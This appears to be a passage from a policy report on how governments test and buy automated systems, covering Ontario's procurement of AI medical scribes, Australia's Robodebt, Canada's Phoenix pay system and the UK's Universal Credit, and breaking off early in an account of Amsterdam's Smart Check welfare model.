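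The publicized figure was closer to the laboratory result. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2024) listed five highlights of the study, all benefits, including "70% to 90% less time spent on paperwork". Another highlight was that 79% of participants could spend more time on patient care. Yet participants' reported hours of patient care fell slightly, from 36.9 to 34.7 a week, a change that could be due to chance. Both findings could be true if doctors typed less during visits and gave patients more attention.

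Even the saving of about three hours a week looks high. The trial had no comparison group without scribes, and participants estimated their own hours. Recorded use averaged about 115 consultations per clinician, or roughly seven a week. If each visit saved nearly four minutes, as in the laboratory, seven visits would save less than half an hour. Clinicians may have used the scribes for their longest visits, or the usage data may be incomplete. But 82% of clinicians wanted to keep using the scribes, and the trial is better evidence that they liked them than of how much time the scribes saved.

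The researchers measured accuracy less precisely. They tested six products in the laboratory and rated the transcripts and notes as poor, good or excellent. They did not publish an error rate. Critical errors were rare, but all six products left out part of the patient's account of the illness. Of the clinicians in the field, 66% found the notes accurate and 49% agreed that any errors were minor. The researchers concluded that the scribes needed continuing evaluation for accuracy and safety.

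The trial probably helped bring about the purchase. Clinicians had tried the kind of product the province then bought, and the approved list took effect nine months after the evaluation. However, the funded project included a "spread and scale strategy" alongside the evaluation, so officials were planning for wider use before they had the results. The trial also provides little evidence about most of the listed products. Even if Supply Ontario approved all six the researchers had tested, the other 14 suppliers had no product in the study.

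### How a bidder could pass with no points for accuracy

Supply Ontario judged the bids in two stages. In the first, suppliers stated that their own products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. This was self-attestation. Suppliers that made these statements went on to the second stage, where they needed 371 of 530 points to get on the list. The criteria and average scores come from the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026):

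| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security controls, risk assessments and outside audits | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
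| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

Bidders needed 371 of 530 points to pass, and no criterion had its own minimum score. Security, accuracy and bias controls were worth 123 points together, so a bidder could score zero on them and still pass with 407 if it got full marks on everything else. A presence in Ontario was worth 159 points. A bidder without one could score at most 371, so it would fail if it lost a single point on any other criterion.

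The average approved supplier would still have passed without its 12 points for accuracy, scoring 393, but would have failed without its points for being in Ontario, scoring 269. The accuracy test could change the result only for suppliers close to the pass mark.

A province may have good reasons to favour local companies. Supply Ontario also argues that the mandatory requirements in the first stage and the points in the second together gave enough weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. A mandatory requirement is in principle stronger than any number of points, because a bidder can't make up for failing it, but in this tender a supplier could meet one by stating that it complied.

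### The test with two recordings

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave all the bidders the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders produced notes with their own software and sent them in. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, the provincial health agency, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

Nine of the 20 approved products invented content, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Evaluators also found the statement "no masses found" where the recording had no discussion of masses. A doctor who later relied on that note might think a colleague had already ruled out a lump. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

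Two recordings are too few to establish an error rate. Every supplier had the same two, so a single unclear drug name could explain many of the 12 drug errors. The test was also too short to show that a product was safe, since a product that makes a serious error in a fifth of its notes has a 64% chance of producing two notes without one. Still, if these products got the drug wrong in only one note in 100, a set of 40 notes would usually contain no such error. The result was a good reason to test the products again with more recordings, speakers and accents.

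Nobody from the province watched the software produce the notes. Suppliers signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario pointed out that they could have altered them or processed the recordings several times. If some suppliers sent only their best attempt, their products probably make more errors in ordinary use than in the test.

The products may also have improved. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped to develop a scribe, says in Glauser (2026), *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, that the tests date from 2024, when models were much less accurate. He is probably right about the general trend, but only a new test would show how well each approved product works now. Supply Ontario did not promise one in its response to the audit.

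The faults were therefore known before doctors could buy from the list. In the US cases, agencies often had not measured errors. Ontario had, but under its scoring system evaluators could not reject a product because of the errors they found.

### Security and bias on the suppliers' word

The tender asked for security documents or a date by which the supplier could provide them, so a missing document did not necessarily break the rules. All 20 approved suppliers declared that they had the necessary documents. Eleven of them submitted no outside audit report or security certificate. Five submitted neither a threat risk assessment, which looks for security weaknesses, nor a privacy impact assessment.

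When a supplier did send an audit report, evaluators checked whether it was on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. Supply Ontario also accepted the suppliers' word that they stored and processed data in Canada. It asked them to describe their controls for bias but not to provide test results, although a scribe may misunderstand patients with certain accents.

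The province then gave clinicians assurances based partly on these declarations. Supply Ontario's *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025) said that approved products "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy". OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, called the list "a curated selection" in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025). OntarioMD described the procurement as "rigorous, open, and competitive". A family doctor who read these statements could reasonably assume that someone other than the vendor had checked each product's security.

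Supply Ontario had no good way to tell an accurate supplier declaration from an exaggerated one. The declarations may all have been true, and the auditors reported no false declaration and no data breach involving an approved scribe.

Suppliers' reports about their own products have similar gaps in the United States. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 completed copies of a form with 23 open questions about a supplier's AI. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a network of mainly state and local public bodies. Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for. Twenty-one of the 39 forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure. Twenty-two received the lowest of three scores for their answers about training data. Some of the published figures could not be checked, such as a claim of 90% accuracy "based on internal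 testing".

The researchers also interviewed 19 suppliers and public officials, who suggested reasons other than dishonesty. Some suppliers treated the form as advertising. Others feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore advise governments to use the form to start a conversation with a supplier, and also to judge the product through independent audits, trials or tests.

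The GovAI form is voluntary and often public, but Ontario was running a tender for places on a provincial list. Supply Ontario could have asked for confidential documents and rejected any bidder that did not send them, so it had less reason to rely on bidders' own attestations.

Better disclosure helps only if the buyer acts on it. Ontario bought a separate system that uses face recognition to verify people's identity online. In one of its own test reports, the supplier described the test group of 214 people as "too small", and the group was not diverse enough to represent the population. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry in charge did not challenge the report and had no plan for more representative tests. The ministry says that since the audit it has introduced the system in phases, with more diverse testers and in-person alternatives.

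### Doctors as the final check

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, rejected the criticism of the scribes. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, he said that practitioners would always review the notes and that the errors had come up only during testing. But he also said that doctors using scribes were saving five to seven hours a week, so the software was clearly in use. Shelley Spence, the auditor general, replied that her own doctor had used one during her recent visit.

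Physicians made a stronger case for relying on review. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, told Glauser that doctors must correct a scribe's note just as they would correct a medical student's. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, found that his scribe had described a patient who had two drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol, and corrected the note at once. Some doctors spell out drug names or say both the brand and generic names, which makes the software more likely to record them correctly.

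But as with the chat tools at Veterans Affairs, omissions are harder to spot than a wrong drug name. Missing mental-health details were the most common fault in Ontario's test. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) also argue, in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy.

Careful review also takes up some of the time that scribes save, and estimates of the saving vary widely. Crawford's figure is about twice what clinicians reported in the Ontario trial. A US study that Glauser cites found a saving of 16 minutes per eight hours of patient care, or about an hour and a quarter in a 37-hour week. If a doctor sees 25 patients a day and spends one extra minute checking each note, the checks take about two hours a week. That would use up part of the saving reported in the Ontario trial and more than all of the saving found in the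 US study, which gives busy doctors a reason to skim the notes.

OntarioMD tells doctors in its guidelines to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had done so. A required confirmation would create an accountability record, although a doctor could still confirm without reading the note carefully.

England places more of the burden on suppliers. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England told health organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes that had been assessed for safety and compliance and registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. Suppliers must also meet clinical requirements meant to show that their systems are accurate.

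### What Supply Ontario agreed to change

The auditor general addressed five recommendations to Supply Ontario, which accepted four and part of the fifth. It refused to give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight in future AI tenders, but agreed to set minimum scores. Minimum scores are probably more useful than extra weight, because even if accuracy had been worth 100 of the 530 points, a bidder could have scored zero for it and still passed. However, Supply Ontario said that the minimums would emphasise security and privacy controls, and did not mention accuracy.

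Some of its other commitments were weaker than the recommendations it had accepted:

- The auditor general called for mandatory live demonstrations. Supply Ontario said it would "consider" them.
- She wanted the software to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed each note. Supply Ontario said it would work with suppliers to find out whether future tenders could require this.
- She recommended studying the rules of other jurisdictions. Supply Ontario promised to review guidelines from Ontario's own privacy commissioner.

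Supply Ontario was firmer about security audits and bias tests. It said that all scribe contracts now require an outside security audit report every year, and that suppliers in future AI tenders will have to provide bias test results.

Apart from the annual audit reports, these changes mostly concern future purchases. The current arrangement runs from April 2025 to April 2028, with an optional extra year (Supply Ontario, *Tender-20123*). In January 2026, two months after the period covered by the audit and four months before its publication, Supply Ontario (2026) invited more suppliers to apply, seeking companies that could support use across the province.

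### Tools outside the approved list

Even an imperfect list may be safer than leaving clinicians to choose for themselves. In September 2024, before the list existed, an Ontario hospital had a privacy breach involving an unapproved transcription tool. A former staff member had used the tool, which recorded patient information discussed at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A contract with agreed privacy terms might have prevented the breach. But health organisations can still use scribes that are not on the list.

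Ontario's experience with chatbots suggests that giving staff an approved tool is not enough to draw them away from unapproved ones. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI site approved for the province's civil servants, and all of them had access to it. The Auditor General of Ontario found that it accounted for about 6% of their use of such sites between April and August 2025. The ministry had not blocked many of the unsafe alternatives, and only 3% of staff had completed its optional training on responsible use.

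The ministry says that since the audit it has blocked high-risk AI sites and run more education sessions on Copilot Chat, which now has about 23,000 monthly users in a workforce of 55,000. The auditors have not yet checked those statements.

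## Two earlier failures: Australia's Robodebt and Canada's Phoenix pay system

Ontario approved medical software after its own evaluators had found faults in it. About a decade earlier, two governments had launched software on a much larger scale despite similar warnings. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients who often did not owe it, and Canada's Phoenix system paid tens of thousands of public servants late or incorrectly. Neither was AI in today's sense, but investigators later obtained the emails and questioned the officials, so the record of who knew what, and when, is clearer than in most AI cases.

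### How averaging created false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to late 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported themselves, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department's software spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and subtracted what the person had reported for each one. The department then asked the person to explain any difference, and demanded repayment if they could not show that the reported earnings were right.

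Suppose a woman works in a warehouse from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns $26,000. She then loses her job, claims a benefit from January to June and correctly reports no income. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
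| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $550 | $100 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The woman owes nothing, but the department demands $5,850 and may add a 10% penalty of $585. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same all year, and many benefit recipients don't.

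Human Services' own manual described the mistake made in Robodebt. It warned that averaging income over 12 months gives a wrong result for someone who worked for only part of the year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, staff circulated an extract containing this warning in June 2016.

### The checks that limited the old method

The department had compared tax and benefit data for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to review a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay details. Officers seldom used averaging, and when they did, the recipient had often agreed that the result matched their real income.

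Robodebt dropped most of this work. The department gave recipients an income figure and left them to disprove it or face a debt, with the penalty to follow automatically. This account is based on extracts from the 2023 royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, on the website of Self-Employed Australia.

Human Services planned to carry out 866,857 reviews over four years and expected them to save $1.2 billion. This was impossible with the old checks, because at 20,000 files a year its officers would have needed 43 years. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, enough to reach everyone on the list in 43 weeks.

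### What each trial measured

The royal commission traced the scheme from an idea in 2014 to full operation. The table is based on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) and information from the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Department of Social Services, which appears in the last column, was responsible for welfare policy and law.

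| Stage | What officials learned | Legal and policy advice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis, 2014 | Just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount officers calculated by hand | Social Services lawyers advised that averaged debts might not comply with the law |
| Manual pilot, May to June 2015, with 1,000 people and then 1,600 | About 60% of people did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed | Social Services had advised in January that the plan needed new legislation; by May a policy official accepted averaging as a last resort |
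| Manual programme, from July 2015 | A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned that the process missed information needed to calculate debts | A tribunal set aside one debt in 2016 for lack of fortnightly pay details; another tribunal decision accepted averaging |
| Limited online trial, from July 2016 | The software was unfinished, the letters worked badly and many recipients could not deal with the department online | Human Services' lawyers had advised on 30 June that an automatic penalty for people who did not respond would break the law |
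| Full online operation, from September 2016 | Complaints grew and almost tripled in December | Human Services had still not obtained advice on whether its use of averaging was lawful |

The two inquiries give different dates for the online launch. The Attorney-General's Department gives 11 July 2016, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission gives September. The system probably began limited operation in July and opened fully in September, when the trial ended.

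The 2014 analysis was the only one of these exercises that measured accuracy. The 95% figure does not show how large the differences were, and some may have been a few dollars, but it was a strong reason to check how large they were before sending anyone a bill.

The 2015 pilot tested whether the manual process worked. Its result was important because under Robodebt a person who did not respond could receive a debt based on averaged income, so a high rate of non-response meant many unreliable debts. At the later rate of 20,000 letters a week, 60% non-response would have meant that the department averaged the incomes of 12,000 people every week.

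This result could not have influenced the original decision, because cabinet's spending committee had approved the scheme, with a start date of 1 July, on 25 March 2015, before the pilot began. Afterwards, staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but according to a November email, it would not go to her. The royal commission thought she might have preferred to hear the results orally, or that her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

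The same month, Human Services proposed extending the reviews to another 780,000 people, citing the scheme's "successful compliance outcomes". A minister's office returned that proposal unsigned because events had made it out of date. But the government's budget update in December included a similar extension, which it expected to save $1.3 billion over three years.

A claim of success therefore helped the scheme grow, even though the pilot had gone badly in one important respect. The department looked mainly at the money it expected to recover, and by that measure a false debt counts as a success until somebody disproves it. A later statistic had the same fault. Human Services reported that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. But the 80% would include false debts like the warehouse worker's, so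 the real error rate could have been much higher.

Scott Britton, who managed the work, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he had resisted a full launch because the system was not ready. He went on leave in September 2016 and learned while away that the department had ended the trial and gone live. He soon left for another department. His account favours him, since he had helped develop the scheme and had defended averaging in 2015. But the faults he described fit what happened next. The online system worked so poorly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

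### Legal advice that did not stop the scheme

In February 2015, Human Services told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet's spending committee a month later did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Ministers who saw only that proposal had no reason to ask whether averaging was lawful.

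The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined the conduct of six people. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal. It made the same finding about Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, for misleading the government complaints investigator, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Campbell. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

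Officials had another chance to stop the scheme in January 2017, when newspapers and broadcasters were reporting many complaints about it. Campbell was on leave, and her stand-in, Barry Jackson, noticed that colleagues defended averaging by saying the department had always done it. He asked which law allowed it. A deputy told him that averaging was at least in the policy and that the legal answer was complex. The royal commission found that Campbell then told staff to stop working on his request, because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

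Outside reviews did not stop the scheme either. Officials misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says the government's digital agency had four days for a review it had expected to take four weeks, and asked that nobody present its work as an endorsement. The New Daily (2023) reports that the consulting firm PwC never produced a final version of its critical review because the department told it a slide presentation was enough.

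In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government then stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, about five years after Social Services' lawyers had first warned against doing so.

By then, the scheme had recovered more than $750 million from over 380,000 people, according to The New Daily. The government promised to repay what it had wrongly collected. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA. The refunds alone would have cancelled much of the $1.2 billion in planned savings. The royal commission learned that several people had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. By July 2017 the minister then in charge,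 Alan Tudge, knew of at least two deaths in which the families considered the scheme a factor.

Australia had written legal advice from 2014, but nobody had to produce it before the scheme could expand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on the budget process. If such a rule had applied at the time, Cabinet should at least have seen the 2014 advice.

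### How Canada cancelled the Phoenix pilot

Canada cancelled a planned pilot that could have exposed the faults in its Phoenix pay system. In 2009 the government began to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It also planned to move the pay work of 46 of those departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It expected to save C$70 million a year, mostly by replacing about 1,200 pay advisers with 550 staff.

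The trouble began with the budget, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves spending, had allowed $155 million for the new software. In 2012 the contractor, IBM, estimated the cost at $274 million. The three executives in charge did not ask for more money. Instead, they cut the project to fit:

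- They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of back pay.
- They decided not to test some functions.
- They assigned fewer people to the work.
- They shortened the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two.

The last change made it much harder to learn from the first group of departments before adding the second.

The pilot would have run the finished Phoenix system in one department while the old system kept paying people. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable. They could not reschedule it without delaying the launch, and they did not assess what they would lose by skipping it. Eight months later, they launched Phoenix in 34 departments.

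The remaining tests were also incomplete. The auditors reviewed 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch. Thirty were missing. Of the other 81, about 16 had failed their tests, and the department responsible, Public Services and Procurement Canada, had not retested them. It also had not tested Phoenix as a whole.

The pay centre was already struggling. Its advisers could handle about 150 employees' files each, but the department had given them 200 each. The plan relied on each adviser handling 400 once Phoenix was in use. The executives kept this assumption and transferred the remaining files.

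### Warnings that did not reach the top

In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies reported serious concerns about Phoenix. In February, the consulting company Gartner, which the Treasury Board's staff had hired, warned that the system might not pay people accurately or on time. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and keeping the old system running alongside Phoenix. Phoenix's executives did not consider this advice before the launch.

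A second outside review concluded that Phoenix was ready, even though it had found security risks and untested emergency plans. The executives had helped write the review's interview questions and had approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project.

On 18 February 2016 the executives told the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready. All his information about the project came from them, and they did not mention the serious problems they knew about. Internal audits could have given him a separate view, but the department never carried out the four that its files showed it had intended.

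Phoenix went live on 24 February in the first 34 departments and on 21 April in the other 67. It lacked safeguards of all three kinds:

- **Containment.** The department finished its emergency plan less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. All but one of the plan's scenarios kept Phoenix running while staff fixed the problem.
- **Access control.** The department knew of serious security risks, including unauthorised access, that it did not expect to fix until December. It had found four high privacy risks in a preliminary assessment in 2012 and never completed the final one.
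- **Accountability record.** Nobody documented the decision to go live.

In early April 2016, 30% of employees had an error in their pay, and a year later 51% did. By June 2017, departments had more than 494,500 pay requests waiting and over $520 million in overpayments and underpayments to settle. In 2018 the Auditor General of Canada reported that Phoenix had cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars and was less efficient than the system it had replaced.

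In a message to Parliament, the Auditor General of Canada (2018) acknowledged that the auditors could show how the project failed but had more trouble explaining why nobody stopped it. One possible reason is escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing project because one has already invested in it (discussed in a later section).

The government had also made it hard to delay Phoenix, because it had weakened its ability to run the old pay system before it knew whether the new one worked. In January 2016, officials told deputy ministers that they lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system going. Some advisers had already left, because many had not wanted to move to Miramichi.

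### Two ways to misuse a trial

Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt before there was a pilot, and officials used claims of early success to support its expansion. In Canada, managers treated a pilot as a delay, and Phoenix never had one. Neither case fits the simple account in which a good pilot persuades a government to expand.

Planned savings explain more of what happened. Both governments had budgeted for the savings before anyone had tested the systems, so a bad result threatened the budget as well as the software. Australian officials left the pilot's results out of a written brief to the head of the department, and Canadian managers avoided getting any results. A rule requiring a pilot might have changed the Canadian decision, but it would have done little in Australia, where officials already had one. They needed a rule about what the pilot had to show and who had to see the results.

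### What applies to AI

An agency that judges an AI fraud detector by how many people it flags, or how much money it demands, will count false accusations as successes, as Human Services did. Agencies also need to know who will catch errors once they remove their own checks. Robodebt relied on recipients to catch errors, though most had not responded in the pilot. The US agencies described earlier rely on their employees, who are better placed to notice mistakes but may be too few or too busy.

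A department can usually withdraw a chatbot more easily than Canada could withdraw Phoenix, because its staff still know how to do the work without it. The department loses that advantage if it cuts those staff as soon as it introduces the chatbot.

The comparison with AI is weakest on testing. Robodebt's averaging followed a fixed formula, so anyone could calculate whom it would harm, and a single legal opinion could have settled whether using it was lawful. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may change it. An agency therefore has to measure the model's errors on a sample of real cases and repeat the test after updates. Legal advice is still necessary, but it can't show how often the model is wrong.

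Errors may also be harder for the affected person to notice. Phoenix's mistakes came to light within weeks because public servants knew roughly what they should be paid, whereas a patient may never learn that an AI scribe left a symptom out of his medical record.

Rules that apply only to AI could miss another scheme like Robodebt. A formula that divides income by 26 would probably fall outside the US memorandum on high-impact AI, however much harm it did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme instead made recommendations about automated decisions in general. It proposed that agencies explain in plain language how they use automation, publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek a review. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit such systems for technical faults, fairness and bias.

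### What Australian auditors have found about AI

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has since found agencies using AI before they had rules for it. In mid-2024, 56 government bodies were using AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and at least 20 had no internal policy on it, according to Information Age (2025). Only 27% had a policy on checking that their AI worked properly. Services Australia, which now runs the welfare payments that Human Services used to run, was among those without an internal policy.

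These figures describe paperwork and don't show that any of the systems caused harm. Many of the bodies used AI for research or managing their own IT, where mistakes may affect few members of the public. The count also came shortly before a government-wide policy on responsible AI took effect in September 2024, so some of the gaps may have closed.

ANAO then examined the tax office, which had supplied the income data for Robodebt. In February 2025, ANAO reported that the tax office had 43 AI models in use by May 2024. In August 2024, 74% of the models in use (about 32, if the total had not changed) lacked the completed data ethics assessment that the tax office's own rules required.

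ANAO looked more closely at 14 models that the tax office put into use between July 2023 and May 2024. The office had usually defined the problem each model was meant to solve and the roles of the people involved. But it had only partly checked that the models worked as intended, and ANAO found no evidence that anyone regularly monitored their performance afterwards. ANAO also found no clearly defined process for testing and approving models.

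The tax office did better with its models for checking work-related expense claims. It had assessed them for two possible biases and had done some monitoring. ANAO rated the office's overall arrangements for AI "partly effective" and did not attribute the gaps to a successful pilot.

The tax office agreed to all seven of ANAO's recommendations, including one to complete the missing ethics assessments. ANAO did not recommend suspending any model in the meantime. The office had set targets of December 2025 for an AI policy and risk guidance, and December 2026 for an office-wide system to monitor its models. On that timetable, some models would run for more than two and a half years before the new monitoring was in place.

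The Australian National Audit Office examined how the tax office governed its models but did not test how often they were wrong. Australia's auditor-general, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that her office would need to invest in methods and skills to test more deeply how AI tools work in practice. Until then, agencies will have to compare their models' results with work done by hand themselves, as Human Services did in 2014.

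## Three programmes where a check came before expansion

Officials launched Robodebt and Phoenix despite earlier warnings about both. In three other programmes, a check came before the main expansion: the UK's Universal Credit, an Amsterdam model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and seatbelt cameras in the Australian state of New South Wales. Universal Credit ran on ordinary software, while the other two used AI.

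### Universal Credit: from a national launch to one town

Universal Credit replaces six benefits for working-age households with a single monthly payment. In November 2010 the Department for Work and Pensions announced plans to start taking new out-of-work claims across the country in October 2013 and move everyone off the old benefits by October 2017. Its usual method of settling the policy before building the software would have delayed the launch until April 2015. According to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013), the department could not explain how it had chosen October 2013. A live trial, the "pathfinder", was due to begin in April 2013, only six months before the national launch.

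In February 2013 the Major Projects Authority, which reviews large government projects, found that the department had no detailed plan of how Universal Credit would work. The pathfinder's software could not handle complex cases or changes in a claimant's circumstances, so staff had to process these by hand, which they could not do for large numbers of people. The reviewers also saw potentially serious security risks. After their report, senior officials from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office recommended pausing the programme immediately.

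David Pitchford, the head of the Major Projects Authority, then ran Universal Credit himself for about three months, a period known as the "reset". His team drew up the missing plan and made 99 recommendations. The department gave up the national launch and started with a much smaller trial than it had intended:

| | Plan in 2011 | Launch in April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Four | One |
| Claimants | People on any of the six benefits, including couples | Single people without children who were fit for work, had a bank account and were not homeless |
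| Reporting a change in circumstances | Online | By telephone |
| Calculating gross income | Automatic | By hand |

The first site, Ashton-under-Lyne, opened on 29 April. The department held back the other three until July so that the trial would have suitable controls and would not disrupt other work. By the end of July, the four sites had taken about 1,000 claims. In December 2012, the department still expected 184,000 claimants by April 2014.

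### The missing security and fraud controls

The department wanted claimants to change their bank details and other sensitive information online, but by mid-2012 it could not agree on how to protect those transactions. The pathfinder opened without a complete security system, so claimants had to make these changes by telephone. The department also finished testing the software only after claimants had begun to use it.

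The software also could not identify potentially fraudulent claims, so staff carried out several manual checks on claims and payments. The National Audit Office concluded that such checks would be neither feasible nor adequate nationally. The missing control mattered because the department was counting on saving £1.2 billion a year by reducing overpayments from fraud and error.

This is a real example of what could happen in the invented benefits office, where careful staff do by hand what software must do at a larger scale. Claimants in the trial made more than 90% of new claims online, against a target of 50%, and an official who saw only that figure might have recommended a national launch.

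### Who could stop Universal Credit

The Treasury controlled the programme's funding, and the Cabinet Office had to approve its IT spending. Neither answered to the managers building it. In October 2012 the Cabinet Office rejected a £55 million proposal for hardware and networks that could have supported a national service. It accepted a £2 million version just large enough for the pathfinder, so the department had no approved equipment for a rapid expansion.

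The reviewers had already raised concerns about security and the lack of an overall plan in November 2011 and May 2012. By January 2013 the department had not fully carried out 67% of the recommendations that internal auditors and the Major Projects Authority had made in 2012. Reviews in summer 2012 had also found a "fortress" mentality in the programme team and a habit of reporting good news. The warnings therefore had little effect until officials outside the department called for a pause.

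A vacancy may have helped bring about the reset. Philip Langsdale, who took charge of the programme in autumn 2012, died that December, and the department believed his death had led to it. Iain Duncan Smith, the minister responsible, told Parliament that he had asked for Pitchford as a temporary replacement and that Langsdale had already started the reset programme, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 5th September 2013* (2013). On this account, the minister invited the intervention. The two accounts are compatible, since a minister with no one to run a troubled programme has good reason to accept outside help.

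Pitchford's appointment also made the check less independent, because for those three months the head of the reviewing body ran the programme it had reviewed. The government had told him to open the pathfinder in April, so he could reduce its size but had little freedom to delay it.

### What the slower rebuild cost

By April 2013 the department had spent £425 million on Universal Credit, including £303 million on IT. It decided to write off £34 million, or 17% of the value of its new IT assets. The £34 million estimate came from suppliers the department had asked to assess their own work. The Public Accounts Committee expected a larger loss and called the management "extraordinarily poor", according to UK Parliament's *Universal Credit report*.

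Delay was also expensive. The department had estimated that moving people off the old benefits three months late would reduce its savings by a total of £487 million, about 14 times the write-off. But that estimate assumed a working system would be ready for them. Launching on time without automated fraud checks would also have cost money, because the department could not have made its planned savings on fraud and error, eventually worth £1.2 billion a year.

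After the reset, the department expanded its existing service in stages while it developed the future one, an approach it called "test and learn". It argued that the extra cost would bring the benefits of Universal Credit sooner and more safely. The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit progress update* cautions that the programme could cost too much to be good value, even with large potential benefits. In another outside check on the expansion, the Treasury demanded more realistic plans before it approved the business case in September 2014.

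The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2014) gives the programme's expected net value as £20.7 billion in the autumn 2014 business case. The December 2012 case had put it at £27 billion. The two estimates may cover different periods and use different assumptions, so the difference does not measure the cost of the delay.

Starting small exposed fewer people to the faults. About 1,000 claimants used the unfinished system in its first three months, and staff could check their payments by hand. Canada put its whole federal workforce of 290,000 on Phoenix within two months and could not check their pay that way.

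### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. That year, the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the scandal led it to resign in 2021. Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that a city could do better. Their attempt is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and test results to MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Their joint investigation appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

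When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to refer the application to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the choice of which applications to refer, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Officials also wanted to keep people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much must repay the excess. They predicted that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

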